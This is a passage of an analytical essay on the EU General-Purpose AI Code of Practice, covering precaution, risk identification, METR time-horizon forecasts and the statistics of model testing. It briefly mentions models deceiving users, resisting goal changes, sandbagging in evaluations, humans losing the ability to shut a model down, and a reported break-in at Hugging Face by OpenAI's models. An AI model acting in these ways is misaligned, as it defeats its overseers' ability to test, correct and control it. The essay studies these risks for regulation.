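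Proportionality is difficult to apply to an unknown risk, because a company has to estimate the risk before it can decide how much scrutiny is proportionate. Suppose experts think the yearly probability of a catastrophe is between one in a million and one in a hundred. One company might use the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, one in ten thousand, while another uses the upper end, which is a hundred times higher. If both scale their scrutiny to their estimates, the second will examine the risk far more closely. Recital (c) does not settle which company is right. Precaution is a reason to use the higher figure, at least until better evidence narrows the range.

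In Recital (f), on innovation, signatories recognise that advancing the state of the art includes developing targeted safeguards that preserve a model's benefits, such as safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening its usefulness in biomedicine. They accept that these take more technical effort than blunter methods. A company could cite the recital against a broad restriction on biological questions, even if the restriction were the surest way to prevent misuse.

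The same recital welcomes alternative methods that are more efficient than the usual ones, provided that the company "can demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes". This condition is hard to meet where evidence is scarce, because a company without a good measure of how well the standard safeguard works cannot easily show that a more efficient substitute works as well. Recital (f) is therefore less of a threat to precaution than its title suggests, as long as the AI Office holds companies to the requirement to "demonstrate" those outcomes.

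Neither recital contradicts recital (g). The Communication also requires proportionate measures and a comparison of their consequences, so such limits are an ordinary part of the precautionary principle in EU law. But the Code sets out these limits in more detail than the principle they apply to.

### What a recital can do in a voluntary code

Recitals have limited force even in binding EU legislation. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. A recital can still help a court choose between two plausible readings of an unclear provision.

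The Code is also voluntary, which weakens it further. The legal duties come from Article 55 of the Act, so a company cannot be fined for disregarding recital (g) as such, and the recital does not apply to companies that have not signed. The recital matters in practice when there is a dispute about what the measures require. A signatory that has recognised in writing the role of precaution will find it awkward to argue that future trends are irrelevant to its risk assessment.

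Recital (i) makes this use of recital (g) easier. It requires signatories to read every commitment and measure "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". It also calls for purposive interpretation, reading a provision according to its aim where a narrow literal reading would defeat that aim. The drafters justified this by the rapid pace of AI development. Recital (i) does not mention precaution, but it ties interpretation to the chapter's objective, and recital (g) explains part of what that objective involves when data are missing.

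A company and the AI Office could disagree about what the measures on identification require. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must take model-independent information into account when listing possible systemic risks. Measure 3.1 says to gather this information through methods "such as" literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts of general trends, with a breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk". A company that had reviewed the literature but made no forecasts could therefore claim that it had followed the measure. The AI Office could answer that a literature review is not an appropriate search where there is hardly any literature, and that recital (g) specifically calls for extrapolation. The Office would probably have the stronger argument, since its reading fits both the wording and the purpose.

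The same reasoning could apply to Measure 2.2, which requires an "appropriate" number of risk scenarios in appropriate detail. The Office could ask for a scenario in which far more people use the model than do now.

An argument from recital (g) becomes less convincing as it moves away from risk identification. If the Office argued that precaution obliges a company to withhold a model whenever its tests are inconclusive, the company could reply that the drafters drew only one consequence from precaution, which concerns identification. The Office could point to the recital's first sentence, which does not confine the principle's "important role" to identification. That sentence might decide a close dispute over a vague word in a measure on release, but it is too general to support a new duty.

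A company might in turn cite recital (c) to support a lighter reading of the same measure, and recital (i) does not rank the other recitals. The objective in recital (i) somewhat favours the protective reading, because it mentions assessing and mitigating risk but not reducing burdens. Recital (i) also requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act. This helps the Office, which could use such guidance to explain how precaution bears on a particular measure.

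The precautionary principle may also bind the Commission independently of the Code. Since *Artegodan*, EU institutions have had to apply precaution when they use their powers to protect health, safety or the environment. That duty could apply when the Commission enforces Article 55 against a provider, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The courts developed the duty in cases about products such as medicines, feed additives and pesticides, so applying it to AI models would be new.

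### How the wording changed between the drafts

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the legal scholar Sümeyye Elif Biber, lists the draft's six guiding principles, which include proportionality but not precaution. The draft may still have mentioned precaution elsewhere, because the drafters also left it out of the next version's guiding principles but put it in a recital.

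That recital appears in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024). Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contains it almost unchanged, and the drafters revised it for the final text in July. They also changed the recitals on proportionality and interpretation, which affect how far precaution can apply.

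| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source given for precaution | "see Article 191 TFEU" | "laid down in Article 191 TFEU" | None |
| Extrapolation of trends | Signatories "will take" it into account | Signatories "will take" it into account | Signatories recognise that it "should be taken into account" |
| Uncertainty in the proportionality recital | Detailed measures are particularly important for models with uncertain capabilities and impacts | The greater the uncertainty, the more thorough the measures should be | No mention |
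| Aim that guides interpretation | The "most effective" assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | The Code's objectives, in particular effective and continuous assessment and mitigation | The assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |

The drafters may have removed the reference to Article 191 because that article concerns environmental policy, which made the principle look out of place in a text about AI. Or they may have wanted to loosen the recital's tie to the treaty provision and the case law built on it. They still capitalised "Precautionary Principle", which suggests that they meant the established principle of EU law rather than caution in general.

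The change from "will take" to "should be taken" also seems to weaken the recital, since the Code's measures use "will" for what signatories must do. But it may only be editorial, because the other recitals in the final version also set out what signatories recognise, and the third draft had announced that the drafters would collect and revise the recitals. The drafters also replaced the "and" that had joined precaution and extrapolation with "Accordingly", which presents extrapolation as a consequence of precaution.

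Editing explains the change to the proportionality recital less well. The March version addressed unknown risks directly by calling for more thorough assessment and mitigation where uncertainty was greater. This was closer to a working precautionary rule than anything in recital (g). The drafters deleted it, along with its counterpart, which let a company do less if its model closely resembled others already safely on the market. A signatory could now argue that the drafters rejected the link between uncertainty and scrutiny. The Office could answer that they shortened a long recital and kept its general rule. The final text does not clearly support either reading.

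A similar idea disappeared when the final chapter left out the drafting plan, a list of working principles at the front of the drafts. The December plan called for stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm". It also suggested that a company facing a severe risk should either act to reduce it or robustly demonstrate that the harm was extremely unlikely, which would have placed a burden of proof on the company. The March plan, reproduced in dirittobancario.it's copy of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, kept the call for stricter measures but dropped the suggestion about proof.

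The plan's principle on innovation in risk management, which neither draft listed among the safety recitals, became recital (f). The texts that guide interpretation therefore now include a passage on innovation but not the explicit call for stricter treatment of uncertain risks.

The drafts are not binding. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes each one as a work in progress. They are at most evidence of what the drafters intended.

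### Does the AI Act rest on precaution?

Recital (g) would have more force if the AI Act itself rested on the precautionary principle. Vargas and De Gregorio find that the EU has not formally invoked precaution in its digital policies of the past decade, including the AI Act. The Code is therefore more explicit about precaution than the law it helps to implement. The Act's treaty basis does not supply the principle either. Gulotta identifies that basis as Articles 114 and 16 TFEU, which concern the internal market and personal data.

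Some scholars nevertheless find precaution in the Act's structure. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, calls the bans on practices such as social scoring a de facto application of the precautionary principle, because the law prohibits them before serious harm occurs. Gulotta sees a precautionary logic in the Commission's power to add new uses to the list of high-risk systems, with advice from a scientific panel, before unregulated technology violates people's rights. She would use the principle to guide innovation as well as interpretation, and she accepts that this could slow technological progress.

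Teichmann reads most of the Act differently, comparing it with the safety engineering standard that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, some risks are intolerable, some are so small that no action is needed, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator reduces them until the burden of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He places the banned practices in the intolerable group and high-risk systems in the middle. For high-risk systems, he argues, the Act applies proportional risk mitigation, leaving some risk that society accepts in return for the benefits.

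Vargas and De Gregorio doubt that precaution explains EU digital law at all. They argue that lawmakers replaced scientific evidence as the measure of risk with constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy are hard to measure, and deciding how much of them to accept requires judgements about fairness that experiments cannot provide. Vargas and De Gregorio concede that the Act's bans and the technical threshold for models with systemic risk contain elements of precaution.

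The disagreement depends largely on whether acting before harm occurs is enough to count as precaution. If it is, the bans qualify. But the precautionary principle in EU law also requires scientific uncertainty, and authorities must review their measures as the evidence improves. Lawmakers banned social scoring largely because it conflicts with values such as human dignity and equal treatment, and a new study of its effects would probably not change their minds. Vargas and De Gregorio therefore have the stronger case on this point. Gulotta's updating mechanism is closer to precaution because it draws on scientific advice, but legislators also give regulators such powers over well-understood risks.

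The compute threshold is a better example. A model that crosses it is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class, with all the duties this brings, before anyone has shown that it can do harm. The rule may therefore catch harmless models. The chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote precaution into the Code, also wanted to keep its scope narrow. They had assumed that the safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

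Vargas and De Gregorio's explanation also fits the safety chapter less well than it fits the rest of EU digital law. Biological weapons and attacks on hospital networks threaten people's lives, and scientists can investigate at least some of the steps that would lead to them. The uncertainty about these risks is largely factual, as it was with BSE and virginiamycin, and better evidence could reduce it.

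## Identifying risks that have no record of harm

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires a company to identify risks in two ways. The company must conduct an open search for any large-scale harm that its model could cause, and it must include the four specified systemic risks even if the search finds no evidence for them. Otherwise, a company that looked only at past disasters might leave biological weapons off its list, because it would find no mass-casualty attack carried out with an AI model's help.

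### The open search

The company starts by listing potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. Samwald and colleagues give it five types to work from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that the company must draw on, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Some are very broad, such as "non-human welfare".

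The company then examines the nature of each risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, all taken from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Six further characteristics strengthen the case that a risk is systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it could strike faster than anyone can respond, it could set off other risks, its damage would be hard to undo, or a few people could cause disproportionate harm. The Code sets no minimum number of these six. None of the nine characteristics depends on whether the harm has ever happened. For example, a company can tell from the way viruses spread that the release of a new one would be hard to undo.

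The company also considers where a risk could come from. Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities, such as long-horizon planning, and propensities, meaning tendencies such as deceiving users or resisting changes to the model's goals. It also covers the model's setting, including its access to tools, number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. A company can use these lists to reason from something it has observed to possible harms, even those without precedent. For example, if a new model can work for days without supervision, the company can ask what harm that ability might contribute to.

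Finally, the company decides which of the listed risks are systemic. It has a good deal of freedom, although it must describe its identification process in the Model Report, where the AI Office can check which possibilities it considered. In cases of doubt, under recital (i), signatories should read Appendix 1 in good faith, considering both the probability and the severity of harm, so a company could not dismiss a very severe risk just by calling it improbable.

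### The four risks that every signatory must assess

The specified risks skip this last decision. Appendix 1.4 defines them as follows:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
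- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definitions of CBRN and cyber offence include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and the definition of manipulation includes significantly enhancing the ability to persuade or deceive. These definitions compare what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. This makes the risks easier to study before any attack, because researchers can measure how much a model helps someone with one step of a dangerous task even if nobody has completed the rest.

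A company cannot drop a specified risk at this stage on the ground that the risk has never materialised or that its model seems too weak. After analysing the risk, it may still conclude that the risk is acceptable. For that decision, it must define risk tiers based on capabilities for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

### Risk scenarios

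"Cyber offence" is too general to test, so under Measure 2.2 the company writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. The Code's glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk might materialise, but a useful one would name an actor, a target and a sequence of steps. For a biological risk, a company might describe a graduate student who wants to culture a known pathogen and asks the model for help when an experiment fails. Another scenario might describe a well-funded group that already employs microbiologists and wants to make the pathogen more transmissible.

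The choice matters because the Code relies on scenarios at several later points. The company must base its risk modelling on them, working out the pathways by which the harm could occur. When it tests the model, its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. They need much less skill to meet that standard if the company has imagined only the student than if it has also imagined the well-funded group. Scenarios also help determine whether a new model counts as similar to an older one that the company has already found safe, which exempts it from some testing. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. This condition is easier to meet if the company writes few or vague scenarios.

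The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios, and it is difficult to know when a set is complete if there is no record of harm. A bank can compare its fraud scenarios with last year's frauds, but a company writing scenarios about loss of control has hardly any past cases to compare them with.

### Does the list put catastrophes before fundamental rights?

Researchers have documented discrimination by automated systems for years, but discrimination enters the Code's assessment only through the open search. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Critics object that the final list prioritises catastrophes that may never happen over rights violations that are already happening.

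Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the problem to the Act itself, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. They see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or hallucination (a model's production of false statements) should count only when it comes from those models. They point out that if a leading language model is biased, firms that use it for hiring, lending and content moderation will all reproduce the bias at once, and the harm comes from how widely they have adopted the model. They compare this with finance, where research on systemic risk concentrates more on how failures spread between institutions than on the properties of any one institution. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and makes negative effects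 on fundamental rights one of its four categories of systemic risk.

The drafters have explained only briefly why they chose the four risks. According to Appendix 1.4, they based them on the types, nature and sources of risk in the rest of the appendix and took account of "international approaches", citing recital 110 of the Act. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs mention difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints but do not connect them to the list. They stress that the Act's definition centres on risks specific to frontier capabilities, and they wanted the Commission to enforce the duties only for such risks.

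This legal constraint explains only part of the difference. The Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination often is not, because a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as the best language model. Other laws also deal with discrimination, as do the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems used in employment. But Recital 110, which the drafters cite for the international approaches, mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. And if modest models can discriminate, they can presumably also manipulate, as Hacker and colleagues suggest, yet manipulation is on the list.

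A better argument for the list than the one the drafters gave is that the harms with the least evidence most need a guaranteed place. An open search works reasonably well for discrimination, because a company that looks for evidence will find studies and victims. A company that searches for AI-enabled biological attacks will find no cases, and without the list it could stop there. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier work by Keller and by Kutterer, which similarly suggests that the "systemic risk" label for general-purpose models has more to do with precaution under uncertainty than with identified threats to a system's stability.

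The argument depends on companies conducting the open search in good faith. If a company finds strong evidence of discrimination and then decides that the risk is not specific to frontier capabilities, it need not analyse the risk further. The AI Office can object when it reads the Model Report, but by then the company may be about to release the model.

### Evidence that does not come from the model

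Much of the evidence for identification has to be model-independent information, which can inform the assessment of several models. Measure 3.1 lists eight methods of gathering it. For the risk of an attack on hospital networks, a company could use them like this:

| Method in Measure 3.1 | What the company might look for |
|---|---|
| Web searches | Criminals discussing AI tools on open forums |
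| Literature reviews | Published studies of automated hacking |
| Market analyses | What competing models can already do |
| Reviews of training data | Signs that someone has tampered with the data |
| Historical incident data | Past attacks on hospitals and how they began |
| Forecasts of general trends | Growth in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms |
| Expert interviews or panels | Security specialists' views on which defences would fail |
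| Lay interviews, surveys and consultations | How a long outage would affect patients and staff |

Training data doesn't fit the definition well, since a dataset is usually specific to one model or family of models. The others can all help a company that has not yet trained its model. Only historical incident data depends on past harm, and even then a company can learn from attacks that people carried out without AI.

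The company takes the results into account when it compiles its list of risks and designs its tests. It must also do so when it models the pathways to harm and estimates probability and severity. This makes the later steps better informed, but one mistake can affect all of them. If a company wrongly concludes from the literature that language models cannot help with laboratory work, it may write no scenario in which they do, test only for textbook knowledge and then estimate a low risk. The low test scores and the low estimate would seem to confirm the original conclusion, although both partly result from it.

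The text is also slightly circular. Measure 2.1 requires model-independent information for identifying risks, but the rules for gathering it are in Measure 3.1, under the commitment on analysing risks that the company has already identified. Measure 3.1 calls for a search as broad and deep as is "appropriate for the systemic risk", and a company cannot tailor a search to a risk it has not yet found. The sensible reading is that it should search widely at first and then return to each risk in more depth. The Code allows for this by noting that companies may need to carry out the elements of the analysis recursively.

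### How EU food scientists weigh such evidence

The Code does not rank the eight methods or specify what companies should do when they conflict. A forum post and a systematic review both count as model-independent information. Appendix 3 requires scientific rigour, including reproducible results, but only for tests of the model.

EFSA has faced the same difficulty with chemicals, for which its panels may have animal experiments, computer models, population surveys and confidential company reports that disagree. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) does not rank these sources in advance either, and it lets the scientists choose their methods, from expert judgement to formal statistics. But it does set out three steps for them to follow. They group similar types of evidence into "lines of evidence", weigh each line, and then combine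 the lines into a conclusion about how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer.

Weighing evidence means considering its reliability, relevance and consistency. Reliability is the extent to which the information is correct. Relevance is how much it would help answer the question if it were fully reliable. Consistency is how compatible different pieces or lines of evidence are. A careful survey of how often office workers use chatbots might be very reliable but almost irrelevant to biological weapons. An unreliable rumour about a terrorist group's experiments would be highly relevant. If a company only lists its sources, the AI Office cannot distinguish between these kinds of evidence.

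Hardy and colleagues also distinguish evidence that can answer a question alone from complementary evidence, which can answer it only in combination. For example, data on a substance's toxicity and data on how much of it people consume are complementary, because assessing the risk requires both. The scientists must also consider data gaps, since a missing type of evidence might have changed the answer. If several answers remain possible, their conclusion should give the whole range. They may reduce it to a single answer only if they have agreed with the decision-makers how much support is enough, because setting that threshold is a matter of risk management.

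The guidance applies unconditionally to EFSA, which must document the evidence it considered and how it weighed and integrated it. Its reports should also identify any evidence the scientists excluded. The Code's reporting duties are looser. A signatory describes its identification process and results in the Model Report, with any information needed to understand them, but no measure specifically requires it to list the studies it excluded or explain why it trusted one forecast over another.

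The requirement in *Pfizer* for excellent, independent and transparent scientific advice would be harder still to meet. Under the Code, a company's own employees can gather and interpret all the model-independent information. Consulting experts and members of the public is optional, and the requirement for independent external evaluators covers tests of the model. This is a weakness at the identification stage because the company has a commercial interest in identifying few risks.

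Copying EFSA's procedure would not remove all of these problems. Hardy and colleagues note that data gaps are easiest to detect where legislation or guidance lists the data an applicant must supply, as it does for many regulated products. No such list exists for loss of control. But recording how reliable and relevant each source is would take a company little effort, and it would let the AI Office find the weak points in an assessment without repeating the whole search.

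### Forecasting when a model will become dangerous

Recital (g) calls for companies to extrapolate from current trends, and Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires one such forecast. A company must estimate when it expects to exceed the highest risk tier its models have already reached. It must do this for every risk for which it has set tiers, including at least the four specified risks. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. After release, it must also use its best efforts to gather information relevant to these forecasts through its monitoring.

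METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the trend that a company would be most likely to start from. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates success to task length. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

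*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *H* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. It does not give the time for which a model can run unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 272 hours in a year (27 × 2^(12/3.6)), or almost seven working weeks of 40 hours. The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025 would give only about 89 hours, or just over two working weeks. Two further estimates of the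 doubling time, published in January by METR (2026), fall between these.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon after a year, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | about 272 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | about 187 hours |
| 196 days | Longer period, estimated in January 2026 | about 98 hours |
| 7 months | Original estimate, March 2025 | about 89 hours |

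Suppose a company has set its next tier for cyber offence partly at a horizon of 100 hours, and its best model is now at 27 hours. It would expect to reach the tier in about seven months at the fastest of these rates and about thirteen at the slowest. Measure 1.1(2)(c) allows it to report that range. To be cautious, it would prepare for the earlier date, because having safeguards ready six months late would do more damage than having them ready six months early.

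### How good is the trend as evidence?

The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would then reach a given tier a little over four months earlier or later.

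Time horizons are also hard to measure on very long tasks, because there are few of them and they are expensive to time. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it has since added longer ones. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI, whereas elsewhere difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company should therefore be careful about projecting growth from one part of the scale onto another.

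In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then stood at about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end. Because recent progress had perhaps been faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. However, the March measurement had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to justify much of a revision. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to her original median, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Because Cotra stated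 a distribution and her reasoning, readers can check where she went wrong, and the Code asks companies to state both as well.

The trend's relevance outside software is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and models are easy to train, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Newer models had nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task within a year.

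Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work by their own staff. He calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because METR says that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that its human times reflect someone new to a project. A company that used METR's horizon as a direct measure of what its model could do in a real organisation would probably overstate the model's abilities.

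Outsiders often cannot see the evidence that would settle such questions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations. Appendix 1.3 lists the automation of AI research among the capabilities that are sources of risk. A smaller signatory trying to forecast it has much poorer information than the leading companies.

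### From capability to harm

The trend is good evidence that models will soon complete longer software tasks than they can now. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so the trend is directly relevant to cyber offence. It gives a company reason to write a scenario in which a model carries out most of an attack that once took a team weeks.

It does not show how likely that attack is. Someone has to want to carry it out, get access to a capable model, and evade or remove its safeguards. The model then has to operate in a live network whose administrators are trying to stop it, a much messier task than most of METR's. The defenders may have the same model and use it to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In EFSA's terms, capability and exposure are complementary evidence. A tenfold increase in the time horizon could multiply successful attacks if a lack of skill limits them, or change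 very little if skilled attackers are already plentiful and good defences hold them back.

Even the meaning of a 50 per cent success rate depends on the scenario. Success on half of the attempts is enough for an attacker who can try many times, but repeated attempts help only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company cannot tell from the horizon alone which of these groups the steps of a particular attack belong to.

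The gap is wider for the other specified risks. METR's tasks involve no laboratory work, so they provide very little evidence about whether a novice could grow a virus, and they do not measure whether a model can change a voter's mind. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. For loss of control, longer horizons show that a model could pursue a plan for longer, but a company also needs evidence about the model's propensities to judge whether it would pursue one against its operators' wishes.

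### Would these risks count as purely hypothetical?

The four specified risks would not fare equally well under the *Pfizer* rule against acting on a purely hypothetical risk.

Cyber offence would pass easily. Researchers can explain how the harm would occur and measure the relevant skills, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a real case. That break-in is also evidence for the milder forms of loss of control. The evidence is weaker for the extreme form, in which people permanently lose the ability to shut a model down. Nobody has observed a breach that engineers can contain turn into one that they cannot, whereas the main gap in the virginiamycin case was a missing measurement.

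Biological weapons resemble the antibiotic case more closely. Doctors know how deadly some pathogens are, but it is uncertain how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. If sound studies show that models help people with the difficult steps, the risk is no longer conjecture, even if no attack has occurred. Harmful manipulation would partly meet this standard, because psychologists can measure in experiments whether a model changes people's beliefs, but it is much harder to establish that such changes could swing an election.

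When a company identifies a risk by extrapolation, the strength of its scientific support depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Over one year, the fastest and slowest doubling times above give horizons that differ by a factor of three, and either figure rests on years of measurements. Over five years, the fastest rate gives a horizon of about 2.8 million hours, or some 1,400 years of full-time work, while the slowest gives about 10,000 hours, or five years. That is a difference of more than 270 times, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate. A court could reasonably accept the one-year forecast as scientific support and treat the five-year one as conjecture.

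However, the *Pfizer* test applies to authorities that restrict a product, whereas a company that adds a risk to its list commits itself only to further analysis. Requiring adequate data at that point would make little sense, because the analysis is meant to produce that data. The Act's standard of "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects is a more suitable threshold for the open search.

The stricter test would matter if the Commission used its enforcement powers to restrict a model. Much of the Commission's evidence would then come from the company's own analysis. If the company had left the risk off its list, that analysis would not exist, and the Commission would have to evaluate the model itself or risk losing in court for lack of data.

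## Estimating risk when tests and data are weak

Once a company has listed its risks and written scenarios for them, it tests the model (Measure 3.2), traces the pathways to harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates how likely and how serious each harm is (Measure 3.4). Any error in the tests carries through to the estimate, and the company may have no past cases to check the estimate against.

### What makes a test good enough

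Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" suited to the model and the risk. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as question sets, realistic tasks, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without the model. The company must also do open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model for unexpected behaviour. A fixed test measures only the abilities its designers thought of, so open-ended testing is especially useful for risks without a record.

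Appendix 3 sets three quality standards for tests. A test has internal validity if its results are accurate for the test setting. A company can support this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. A test has external validity if its results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A test can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, if a model fails in every attempt to break into a simulated hospital network, the result may be accurate and reproducible, but it is a poor guide to real hospitals if their software is older and easier to attack.

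Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They might improve the instructions, connect the model to other software, give it more computing power or train it further. If they do this badly, the model will seem safer than it is. The company must minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

The testing team needs expertise in the risk, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Testers with access only to Fable might learn more about the safeguards than about the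 model's abilities.

Even experienced testers can run out of difficult tasks. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

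### No success in sixty attempts

Suppose testers give a model 60 independent attempts to break into a simulated hospital network, and every attempt fails. As with years without an attack, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, where *p* is the model's true chance of success on each attempt. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that the test cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

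*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 5 per cent. The testers would need 299 attempts without a success to lower this limit to 1 per cent, and almost 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

A company could report different risk figures from the same test, depending on its statistical method. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that a frequentist may assign a probability of zero to an event that has never occurred in the data. A Bayesian starts with a prior estimate above zero and updates it with the data, so the result stays above zero.

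| Way of reading 0 successes in 60 | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 |
| Bayesian average, if all rates seemed equally likely beforehand | 1.6% |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 4.9% |

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation that suits them. A company that reports observed frequencies has a reason to collect less data, because a rare event is less likely to appear in a small sample. They focus mainly on how companies classify AI systems, but the same definition of risk applies to general-purpose models. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would add very little work in this example.

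The 5 per cent limit allows only for sampling error. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten on each of six networks, and the model either always or never succeeds on a given network. The testers then have only six independent results, and the model might break into as many as 39 per cent of such networks. Poor elicitation could also hide some of the model's ability. If a skilled attacker would succeed three times as often as the testers, the limit rises from about 5 to about 15 per cent. If the simulated network is unlike a real one, even 3,000 attempts would not correct the resulting error.

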